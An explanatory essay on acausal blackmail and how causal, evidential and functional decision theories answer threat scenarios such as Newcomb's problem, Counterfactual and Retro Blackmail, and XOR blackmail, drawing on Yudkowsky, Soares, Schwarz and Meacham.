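# Acausal blackmail and the least convenient possible blackmailer

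## What acausal blackmail is and which decision theories it affects

Suppose an agent lives in a galaxy too distant for any signal to reach Earth. It resolves to destroy a nearby colony of happy creatures unless it predicts that a woman on Earth will build a monument in its honour. She cares about such creatures and works out that an agent like this may exist and what it would do, so she builds the monument.

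Acausal blackmail is a threat that works through prediction or logical correlation instead of cause and effect. It has four parts. The blackmailer wants something from the victim (the demand) and is prepared to do something she would hate (the harm). Because it will never see what she does, it predicts whether she will comply and makes the harm depend on that prediction. The victim must also predict the blackmailer, because she will never receive a message about the threat. If the woman had never thought about distant agents, the colony might live or die, but no monument would go up and the blackmailer would gain nothing by threatening her.

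In some cases in the literature, the two sides are less separated. The blackmailer may exist in the victim's future, or may study her in secret and deliver its demand only after predicting her answer. These cases still count as acausal because the threat works only if each side predicts the other.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a 1959 lecture on threats and ultimatums in diplomacy, describes a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so he has to make the threat plausible enough. He can at least state his terms and wait for an answer, whereas an acausal blackmailer can do neither. The same limits apply to acausal trade, the cooperative counterpart, which the online forum LessWrong has discussed at length. LessWrong's *acausal trade* describes two agents who cannot communicate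 but who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. Neither can rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement.

The hardest part of acausal blackmail is carrying out a threat after it has failed. Once the woman has refused, destroying the colony uses up the blackmailer's resources and cannot change her answer. The blackmailer would do best if she believed the threat and it never had to act, so she needs very detailed knowledge of the blackmailer before she has reason to think it is not bluffing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised one of the decision theories described below, made this point in a 2014 statement. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim even by trying. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Raemon, quotes the statement and agrees with its conclusion that such threats do not work on humans.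 That conclusion does not extend to idealised agents, and acausal blackmail is mostly of interest as a test of the theories that such agents might follow.

### Newcomb's problem and three kinds of decision theory

Whether the woman reasons well depends on how a choice should respond to other agents' predictions of it. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time puts the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

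Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that B is full, taking B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both. The predictor can follow this argument too, so it typically leaves B empty and the CDT agent gets $1,000.

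Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. If she learns that she took one box, the million is 99 per cent likely to be there, and the expected value is $990,000. If she learns that she took both, the million is only 1 per cent likely to be there, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

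The third kind, called "policy-based theories" here, consists of timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT). These theories evaluate the output of a decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. An FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced the answer "one box". The predictor's forecast is an estimate of that procedure's output, so in the imagined situation the forecast changes along with the act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work they give the same answer to a sum. An FDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one.

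Let V be the value of the outcome. EDT picks the act a with the highest E[V | a], the expected value given that a happened. CDT picks the act with the highest E[V | do(a)], where "do" means intervening to set the act, which changes only what is causally downstream. FDT picks the act with the highest E[V | do(the procedure outputs a)]. This intervention changes whatever depends on the procedure's output, including other agents' forecasts of it.

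EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem for different reasons, but they disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this problem's imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes. An FDT agent also smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of how she decides. Some versions of EDT also recommend smoking, on the grounds that an agent who already knows her own desires learns nothing further from her act, but those versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem as well. An agent following plain EDT responds to any correlation between an act and a misfortune, while one following a policy-based theory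 responds only where something depends on her decision procedure.

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's original problem. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one, and the debate continues in works such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026). Two-boxers admit that one-boxers end up richer, but say this is because the problem rewards irrationality. In a critique of FDT, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it standard lore that an agent would be better off irrational in some situations, and his first example is blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is unfair only if it rewards a way of deciding rather than the resulting act, as it would if a predictor paid people for choosing whichever option came first in the alphabet. Newcomb's predictor responds only to the predicted act, and any agent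 can take one box. This answer probably doesn't end the dispute, because a causal theorist can accept that the problem is fair and still see nothing to gain by giving up $1,000 when box B is already full or empty.

### Choosing an act after looking, or a policy before

A blackmailer's victim often learns something before she decides, such as that a threat exists. A variant of Newcomb's problem shows why this matters. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the other box. When the agent sees the million, CDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT now does too, because the agent already knows what is in box B and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

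The alternative is to choose a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing she might observe. She might see box B full or empty, and either way she can take one box or two, so there are four policies. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, we can calculate each policy's expected value before anyone looks.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
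|---|---|---|
| take B alone | take B alone | $990,000 |
| take B alone | take both | $990,010 |
| take both | take B alone | $10,010 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |

An agent who chooses from this table before looking, and keeps to her choice, takes only box B whenever it is full and leaves the visible $1,000 behind. If she instead waits to choose until she has seen that box B is full, she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. Because she would do this, she will hardly ever see a full box. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the first method policy selection. They note that an agent who selects policies can always imitate one who reacts to each observation, but not vice versa.

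Most people still find it perverse to leave the money. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this case with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a dying traveller from the desert only if she judges, with 99 per cent accuracy, that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe in the city. Many people think he should pay, even though the driver cannot make him. Yet the two cases have the same structure, since in both a large benefit depends on a forecast that the agent will later give up a small sum for nothing in return. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuition is a poor guide to such problems, though they allow that the hitchhiker's debt to the driver for saving his life may also affect people's judgment.

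A CDT agent warned before the prediction would commit to one-boxing, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth. At any point after that, CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because no commitment she makes can affect the prediction. Likewise, if a blackmailer made its prediction before the victim could act, CDT gives her no reason to commit to refusing.

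Policy selection does not by itself remove this dependence on timing. UDT combines it with a second idea, that the agent should imagine changing the output of its algorithm rather than the movement of one body. Soares and Fallenstein credit the combination to Wei Dai and the second idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Yudkowsky's original TDT had the second idea without the first, so "policy-based" describes it only loosely. All of these theories need an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give, which is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein grant that no fully satisfactory account exists, and the FDT paper simply assumes that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on what.

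### Which agents a distant threat can move

The monument case is a Newcomb problem with a punishment instead of a prize. Let e be the probability that the distant blackmailer exists, q its accuracy, H the value the woman puts on the colony and c the cost of the monument. Assume for now that the blackmailer, if it exists, threatens her whatever she is like. If she builds, the colony dies only if the blackmailer exists and misjudges her, which has probability e(1 − q). If she doesn't build, the colony dies with probability eq. Under EDT, she should therefore build when e(2q − 1)H is greater than c. If the blackmailer has a one in a thousand chance of existing and is 99 per cent accurate, and the colony is worth $1,000,000 to her, EDT recommends paying up to $980.

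Under CDT, she should spend nothing on the monument, because a monument on Earth has no effect in another galaxy. This protection doesn't extend to a blackmailer that has made its prediction and turned up in person, ready to carry out its threat. Giving in then causally prevents the harm, so a CDT agent gives in whenever that is the smaller loss.

A policy-based theory gives the same calculation as EDT if the threat exists whatever the victim's policy is, but that assumption may well be false. The output of the victim's decision procedure can also determine whether anyone threatens her, because a blackmailer might threaten only those it expects to give in. Acausal blackmail is therefore an open question only for policy-based theories. Under these theories, a distant blackmailer's prediction can be a reason to act, but one can also argue that refusing prevents the threat.

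### Blackmail, trade and the default

An agent who refuses blackmail needs to know which offers are blackmail. Strictly, blackmail is a threat to expose a secret and extortion is the wider class, but LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* treats the two together, as most of this literature does. They are usually distinguished from trade by comparison with a default in which the other agent does nothing. A blackmailer leaves the agent with two options that are both worse for her than the default, one of which suits the blackmailer. A trader offers her an option that is better for her than the default, and she can decline it without ending up worse off than the default.

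The comparison is necessary because a threat and an offer of help can have the same payoffs. Suppose a man will blow up a car worth $20,000 unless its owner pays him $1,000, and a surgeon charges $1,000 for an operation that would prevent a loss the patient values at $20,000. The owner and the patient each lose either $1,000 or $20,000. But if the man did nothing, the owner would keep her car, while if the surgeon did nothing, the patient would lose $20,000. An agent who refused to pay whenever they faced these payoffs would also refuse the operation.

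It is unclear why the default should have this role. By the time the car's owner has to decide, the man has already made his threat, so she can no longer get the outcome in which he stayed at home. Treating "doing nothing" as the default also gives awkward answers. A bystander who will pull a drowning child from a pond only for $1,000 offers a trade by this test, because the child drowns if he does nothing. Most people would call it extortion, apparently because they take the rescue as the default. This adds a moral expectation to a test that was supposed to depend only on payoffs. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each see the other as the one making threats, because they have different ideas of normal service.

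Another candidate for the default is whatever the other agent would do if it believed that the victim did not respond to incentives. This works in the pond case, provided that the bystander would then have saved the child. But it rewards agents for becoming cruel, because an agent that would blow up cars for pleasure anyway can present its threat as an offer to stop, which then counts as a trade. On a deflationary view, "blackmail" is only the name people give to offers they have already judged it wise to refuse. "Never give in to blackmail" is then empty advice, because people must decide which offers to refuse before they can apply the label. Stuart Armstrong returned to the problem in a LessWrong post titled "Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail".

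The default is even harder to apply in acausal cases. Suppose the victim exists only because of the other agent's prediction of her. If that agent does nothing, she never exists, and she cannot easily say whether that is better or worse for her than paying.

### The least convenient possible world

It is easy to dodge a thought experiment about a blackmailer by objecting to its details. LessWrong's *least convenient possible world* describes a way to prevent this, which is to test an objection in a world where every circumstance counts against it. Suppose a doctor could save ten dying patients by killing one healthy traveller and sharing out his organs. Someone says this would be wrong because bodies often reject organs from strangers. That is medically true but doesn't settle the moral question, so the questioner stipulates that all the organs match. Someone else suggests that the ten patients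 draw lots and that the loser's organs go to the other nine. The questioner stipulates that only the traveller has a blood type compatible with them all. The questioner keeps adding stipulations until the respondent either gives a reason that does not depend on such details or changes her mind.

LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world*, an earlier wording of the same entry, explicitly limits this habit. If the repaired world is all but impossible, the respondent should concede that the argument is valid and dispute only whether it applies to the real world.

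The phrase "least convenient possible blackmailer", which is not a standard term in the literature, applies the same habit to threats. The woman with the monument might refuse because she thinks no distant agent could know her well enough, or that it would never bother to destroy the colony once she had refused, or that for all she knows another agent will destroy a second colony if she does build. Each is a sensible reason to ignore the threat as described, but someone designing a blackmailer can stipulate that none of them applies. She then has to say whether she would still refuse, and why.

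## The researcher who blackmails only agents predicted to pay

The easiest blackmailer to defend against is one that threatens only the victims it expects to pay. It will probably never threaten an agent who would refuse. Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay anyway, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake.

### The Countess and the Baron

*The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, sets out a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A Countess has had an affair with a Baron, who threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Each would lose 100 units of utility if he revealed the affair, and a payment would move 10 units from her to him. The Baron acts second, so he can adopt a tactic, a rule for what he will do if she pays and if she doesn't. The Countess can only pay or refuse.

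The Baron compares his four possible tactics by working out her best reply to each, supposing she knows which one he has adopted.

| The Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | keep silent | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Not-a-word | keep silent | keep silent | refuse | 0 | 0 |
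| Blackmail | keep silent | reveal | pay | 10 | −10 |

The Baron chooses blackmail, and the Countess pays because losing 10 units is better than losing 100. Since he never has to reveal the affair, it makes no difference how much doing so would hurt him. The result would be the same if he also threatened to burn down his own palace. Ellsberg stressed the difficulty of making a costly threat plausible, but Armstrong's model removes it by assuming that the Baron can commit himself and that the Countess believes him.

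Armstrong also describes the pair as two computer programs that can read each other's code. The Countess's program identifies the tactic the Baron's program has adopted, treats it as fixed and picks the best reply. The Baron's program tries each tactic on hers and keeps the most profitable one. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two agents can't both have this vantage over each other, because each would have to treat the other's choice as fixed while also making its own choice depend on it. Newcomb's predictor has it over the person choosing boxes. The Countess's brother, an Archduke, might have it over the Baron, and could then stop the blackmail by threatening to shoot the Baron if he tries it.

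So the Countess loses because of how she decides. If her program refused no matter which tactic it found the Baron using, he would lose 100 units by blackmailing her and nothing by keeping silent. He would therefore keep silent, and she would keep her 10 units. One reader of the post asked what stops her from committing herself to refusal, and another replied that whoever commits first wins. That may be true of a Baron who has already committed himself and won't reconsider, but a more cautious blackmailer would find out how the victim will respond before making any threat.

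### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer of this kind. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, renowned for her honesty, obtains its source code, which lets her predict its behaviour perfectly. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus would lie dormant for a day, and the agent could stop it only by sending her $100 million within that time. If she releases it, she will send the agent her demand and proof of the release. But she is very risk averse, and will release the virus only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

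Suppose the agent follows CDT and the message arrives. The virus is already out, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If it pays, it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, it loses at least $150 million, so it pays. The researcher can work this out from the code beforehand, so she releases the virus.

An agent that selects policies instead compares two rules, and doesn't take the virus's release as given while it compares them:

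- If its rule is to pay whenever such a message arrives, the researcher predicts payment and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million.
- If its rule is to refuse, she predicts refusal and keeps the virus to herself, and the agent loses nothing.

The second rule is better. If a message did arrive, the agent would look up what its rule prescribes for that observation and refuse. The message still matters, because it determines which part of the rule applies. Soares and Fallenstein say that such an agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction. After all, to make that prediction, the researcher has to work out what the agent would do if it saw the virus.

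A CDT agent designing another agent for this situation would design one that refuses. As in Newcomb's problem, it would also commit itself to the better policy, here refusing, if it could do so before the prediction. It gives in only because it chooses again after the message arrives.

### Retro Blackmail

A capable program could presumably rewrite itself to repair this weakness, but Soares and Fallenstein devised a second problem, Retro Blackmail, to show that a CDT agent might not. The virus and the sums are the same, but the researcher now has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent gets a chance to modify itself after she has taken the copy and before she decides whether to release the virus, and she allows for this in her prediction.

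If the agent were going to repair itself so that it would refuse to pay, the researcher could tell this from the original code and would not release the virus. A CDT agent turns down the chance to repair itself because the researcher bases her forecast on the copy, and nothing the agent does to itself now has any causal effect on how the copy behaves. CDT therefore assigns the same probability, p, to the virus's release whether or not the agent repairs itself. The agent expects to lose p × $100 million if it stays willing to pay and p × $150 million if it repairs itself, so the repair appears to increase its expected loss by p × $50 million.

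If the agent is certain that its copy would decline the repair, p is 1, and CDT recommends giving up almost $50 million to prevent the repair. Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. The agent would then pay the researcher another $100 million when the virus appeared, for a total of $149 million, and would believe it had saved $1 million.

Even on its first day of operation, a CDT agent would reject a modification that made it refuse all future blackmailers who work from its original code, because it treats the choice made by the blackmailers' copy of it as independent of its own. Anyone who has kept an early copy of its code can therefore still blackmail it.

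Policy selection alone doesn't fix this. A version of CDT that chose between whole policies would still treat p as the same under either one, so it would still pay. With UDT's second idea added, the agent can reason that the copy is working through the same question by the same method and will reach the same answer. The agent then accepts the repair, because if they both accept it, the researcher will foresee this and there will be no virus, whereas if they both decline it, the agent will lose $100 million.

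This argument requires the copy to run the same procedure as the agent, or one similar enough that their answers are correlated. A researcher with only a rough idea of the agent's character could still make forecasts, but it would be less clear that those forecasts were connected to the agent's present reasoning.

### Mechanical Blackmail and imperfect prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares adapt the same idea in a problem they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Even she can't stop the program once it is running, so there is no doubt that the threat will be carried out if the victim doesn't pay. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and the program then sends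 the victim a letter.

CDT and EDT agents both pay, because the program is already running when the letter arrives and $1,000 is a much smaller loss than $1,000,000. An FDT agent who gets the letter compares two hypothetical situations. If her decision procedure outputs "pay" when it receives such a letter, the blackmailer almost certainly starts the program and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer almost certainly never starts the program. The second is better, so she refuses.

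A perfect predictor never sends the letter to an agent who would refuse. To test whether the case for refusing depends on this, Yudkowsky and Soares let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose she wrongly predicts that an agent who would refuse is going to pay 0.09 per cent of the time. An agent who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse has a 0.09 per cent chance of getting it and losing $1,000,000, which is an expected loss of $900. So FDT still recommends refusing, even to an agent who is holding the letter, knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, and will lose $1,000,000 if she refuses.

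If the error rate is slightly higher, FDT recommends paying. The two expected losses are equal when the rate is 0.1 per cent. The paper gives 0.011 per cent as an example of a rate at which the agent should pay, but by its own figures this should be 0.11 per cent, where the expected loss from refusing is $1,100.

### When refusing is the better policy

These cases fit a general condition, which summarises their arithmetic and does not come from either paper. Let D be the damage the victim suffers if she refuses a threat, and P the price of making it go away. Let s be the probability that she receives a threat if she is someone who would pay, and r the probability that she receives one if she is someone who would refuse. Then refusing is the better policy if

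r × D < s × P.

The left side is a refuser's expected loss, and the right side is a payer's. The condition assumes that the blackmailer always carries out the threat if the victim refuses, that payment always prevents the damage, and that the victim loses nothing if no threat is made.

| Case | s | r | Expected loss from paying (s × P) | Expected loss from refusing (r × D) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
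| Counterfactual Blackmail | 1 | 0 | $100 million | $0 | refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail, perfect prediction | 1 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 | refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail, error rate 0.0009 | 1 | 0.0009 | $1,000 | $900 | refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail, error rate 0.0011 | 1 | 0.0011 | $1,000 | $1,100 | pay |

A CDT or EDT agent that has already received the threat ignores r and s, and pays if P is less than D.

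We can call a blackmailer sensitive if the chance that it threatens someone depends heavily on whether it expects that person to pay. An agent should refuse only if r/s is smaller than P/D, so the lower the price is relative to the damage, the more sensitive the blackmailer must be. In Counterfactual Blackmail, P/D is two-thirds, and an agent should refuse even if the researcher threatens refusers half as often as payers. In Mechanical Blackmail, P/D is one in a thousand, so an agent should refuse only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a thousandth as often as payers.

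The same point can be put in terms of accuracy. Suppose a blackmailer threatens exactly those agents it expects to pay and is right with probability q about both payers and refusers. Then s is q and r is 1 − q, and refusing is better when q is greater than D/(D + P). This threshold is 60 per cent in Counterfactual Blackmail and just over 99.9 per cent in Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer can therefore make paying more attractive by asking for less. If the damage has no upper limit, any chance of a mistaken threat makes the condition fail.

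The example supposes a very accurate blackmailer, and she has a reason to be careful. She gains $1,000 if her victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so running the program is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of being paid. The researcher with the virus would need to be at least 60 per cent sure, even if she didn't mind risk. A blackmailer who could hurt victims without losing anything herself would have less reason to leave refusers alone. If a blackmailer ignored the victim's policy altogether, r would equal s, and paying would be better whenever the price was less than the damage.

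Even a small doubt about whether the blackmailer is sensitive can matter. Suppose a potential victim of Mechanical Blackmail thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the blackmailer makes no predictions and sends the letter to everyone. If the blackmailer does make predictions, the error rate is still 0.0009. Then r is about 0.0109, and the expected loss from refusing rises from $900 to about $10,900, so a policy-based agent should pay.

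### Is refusing rational once the threat has arrived?

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which refusing to pay seems absurd. An agent has a secret that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it hidden by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. A defender of FDT replies that the blackmailer would probably have left her alone if she were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz can't see how this is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so even an FDT agent might find herself in this position. He also stipulates that the agent is certain she will never face a similar choice again, so she gains nothing by showing future blackmailers that she is tough.

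FDT may not recommend refusing in this case as it stands. Suppose she would give $1,000,000 to avoid ruin. Refusing is then the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. If it wrongly threatens one refuser in 10,000, which most people would call extremely reliable, refusing has an expected cost of $100 and paying costs at most $1. FDT would then recommend paying, as Schwarz does. But he can stipulate that the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, and FDT then recommends that she accept ruin to save $1.

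Yudkowsky and Soares accept that conclusions like this are odd. Their main defence is that agents who refuse do better, but that depends on which agents we compare. Suppose 10,000 agents who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse face the version of Mechanical Blackmail with an error rate of 0.0009. All of the payers get the letter, and they lose $10 million in total. About nine of the refusers get it, and they lose about $9 million in total, so the refusers do slightly better as a group. Among agents who get the letter, though, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000.

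Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well its followers do in the decision problems they face, however those problems came about, and by that test paying is the better choice. He says he can't prove that this is the right test, and that neither side can prove its view of the $1 case from neutral premises.

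A commenter on Schwarz's post replied with an argument from LessWrong that the victim cannot be sure the threat is real, because she may be a hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer is imagining. If she decides to refuse, she is probably the hypothetical one, and her decision prevents the threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. The argument is strongest if the blackmailer predicts by running a detailed simulation of the victim, who might then be unable to tell which one she is. But a blackmailer might instead forecast her choice from her past behaviour, without simulating any experience. FDT would still recommend refusing if the forecast depended on her decision procedure in the right way, and the argument does not cover that case.

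A comment on the LessWrong discussion *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* offers another reply: an agent should refuse if the threat really depends on her decision, and if a committed refuser receives a letter anyway, this dependence never existed. That is true if the prediction was supposed to be perfect. But we should expect a fallible blackmailer to occasionally send a refuser a letter by mistake, even when the dependence exists. Such a letter is evidence, but not proof, that the blackmailer is not sensitive. Schwarz stipulates that the victim is in this position, so the comment doesn't show that she should refuse.

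A second comment in that discussion says it makes no sense to ask what the victim should do if the blackmailer can predict her perfectly, because she has no real choice and can only find out what kind of agent she is. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar complaint, that FDT agents are deluded in thinking they can control an abstract function or an event in the past. In a deterministic world, they say, a CDT agent can't perform any act except the one she performs, but she still does well to imagine performing others and compare the results. An FDT agent likewise imagines her decision procedure having different outputs and compares the results. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any principled objection to imagining different outputs would also count against imagining different acts.

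This defends FDT against the charge of delusion, but it doesn't show that a procedure's output is the right thing to evaluate. Schwarz points out that the evaluation is strange, because most of the value an FDT agent finds in refusing comes from situations in which no threat arrives and she refuses nothing. She therefore can't be considering what would happen if she refused, since she can refuse only if she is threatened. He recommends that FDT's defenders say openly that they are asking what would happen if FDT gave a certain output.

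Once they say this, the two sides can agree about every outcome and still disagree about what to do. A causal theorist can accept that it is best to be someone who refuses, and even that she should become such a person if she gets the chance before the prediction, but still deny that this makes refusing rational after a threat has arrived. Defenders of policy-based theories think the rational act is whatever the best policy prescribes. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a self-described rant on LessWrong, uses a $100 blackmail demand to criticise the way this debate usually goes, beginning with the argument that refusers get more utility because nobody blackmails them. As its title suggests, it calls for the argument to include metaphysics as well as a count of who ends up better off.

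A similar dispute arises about real extortion, which involves no predictors. In *Act Utilitarianism, Rule Utilitarianism, Rebellion, Resistance*, Sunstein (2026) discusses how people and institutions should respond to extortion, in light of the Trump administration's efforts in 2025 to punish law firms, universities and others. He connects the question to the old debate between act utilitarians, who judge each act by its consequences, and rule utilitarians, who judge acts by rules that have good consequences. A university's refusal to give in can affect what the government tries next and how other universities respond. A causal theorist can count these effects in favour of refusing, but Schwarz stipulates that his victim's refusal will have no such effects.

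### Pride, commitment and earlier plans

Schwarz suggests another way to get the benefits of refusing: change what the agent cares about. If a man is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than pay her, CDT tells him to refuse. A blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with social and vengeful feelings than an FDT agent, and he suggests that evolution may have done something similar with us.

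This is probably good enough for most human purposes, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine a fixed procedure giving a different output. But it doesn't tell us what an agent without pride should do. A CDT agent in Retro Blackmail also wouldn't choose to become proud after the researcher had copied its code. It would reject pride, as it rejected the repair, because the change wouldn't affect the forecast and would increase the agent's loss if the virus came.

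A defender of CDT might also say that the theory isn't at fault when agents pay blackmailers, because those agents are just unlucky to have no way of committing themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines a general form of this defense from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argue that a disaster doesn't count against a theory if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves to future acts. Meacham rejects this. An agent who can bind herself has more options than one who can't, so she faces a different decision problem, and a theory's good results in her problem don't excuse its bad results in the other. He notes that omniscience would also help agents avoid bad results, but we still count a theory's bad advice to agents who aren't omniscient against it.

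The excuse would be better if no theory could avoid these disasters without binding. Meacham describes one that can. On his "committal decision theory", an agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start, whether or not she ever had a chance to bind herself. She gives each complete strategy S a score:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w).

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, ic(w : S) is her initial degree of belief in w supposing she follows S, and iu(w) is the value she initially gives to w. She then performs the act that the highest-scoring strategy prescribes for her present situation. In Counterfactual Blackmail, she therefore refuses to pay, provided her starting point comes before the researcher's prediction.

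As with CDT, she can suppose that she follows a strategy either causally or evidentially, and the two can lead to different choices in Retro Blackmail. If she supposes it causally, her strategy has no effect on a copy of her original code, so she still pays. If she supposes it evidentially, a strategy of refusing is good evidence that the copy would refuse too, so she refuses. Meacham's theory therefore has the same problem as a version of CDT that only selects policies.

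An obvious worry is that she should act on her current beliefs rather than her initial ones. Meacham replies that her strategy already specifies what to do given each set of beliefs she might come to have, so she doesn't ignore what she has learned. If the worry is that she should maximise expected utility by her current beliefs, it assumes the standard theory he is questioning. He thinks we should accept a rule like his to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. This doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, because Schwarz finds the advice to refuse plainly wrong.

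Meacham admits that his rule has counterintuitive results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the company at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. A victim of blackmail could have the same problem. She might see that refusing is the best policy and sincerely resolve to refuse, but give in as soon as she reads the letter. A good predictor forecasts what she will do when the threat comes, so her resolution protects her only if she would keep it.

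## Evidential blackmail: a demand for money with no threat behind it

A blackmailer who makes threats risks the victim's refusal. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who avoids this risk. She makes no threats and tells only the truth, but still gets $100 million from an agent that follows EDT.

The agent again trades on the stock market. It has heard rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. The researcher has no part in any scandal, but she finds out whether there is one. As before, she can predict the agent's behaviour perfectly from its source code. She drafts a message asking for $100 million and predicts whether the agent would pay on reading it. She sends the message only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent would pay. The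 message explains this procedure without revealing which of the two is true.

### Why EDT pays

An EDT agent that has read the message treats its own choice as evidence about whether there is a scandal. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, and it would have paid any sum below $150 million, although its expected loss from the scandal was only $600,000 before the message came.

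A CDT agent refuses. If it now thinks a scandal has probability p, it expects to lose $100 million + p × $150 million by paying and p × $150 million by refusing, so refusing is better whatever p is. A policy-based agent also refuses, because its decision procedure affects whether the researcher sends the message but not whether there is a scandal. Only the EDT agent pays here, whereas both CDT and EDT agents paid in Counterfactual Blackmail.

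The cost of being willing to pay is clearest before any message arrives.

| Agent | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | no message, loses $150 million | gets the message, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Would refuse | gets the message, loses $150 million | no message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

Suppose there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and four in each group suffer a scandal. The researcher writes to the 996 payers without a scandal and collects $100 million from each. Among the refusers, she writes only to the four with a scandal. As an evidentialist can point out, payers who get the message lose less than refusers who get it. But this is only because the researcher writes to payers without a scandal and refusers with one.

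### The termite letter

Yudkowsky and Soares call their version of the problem XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if exactly one of these holds: she has termites, or she will pay $1,000 on receiving it. This condition is an "exclusive or", abbreviated XOR. An EDT agent pays, so any good enough predictor who knows this can reliably take her money.

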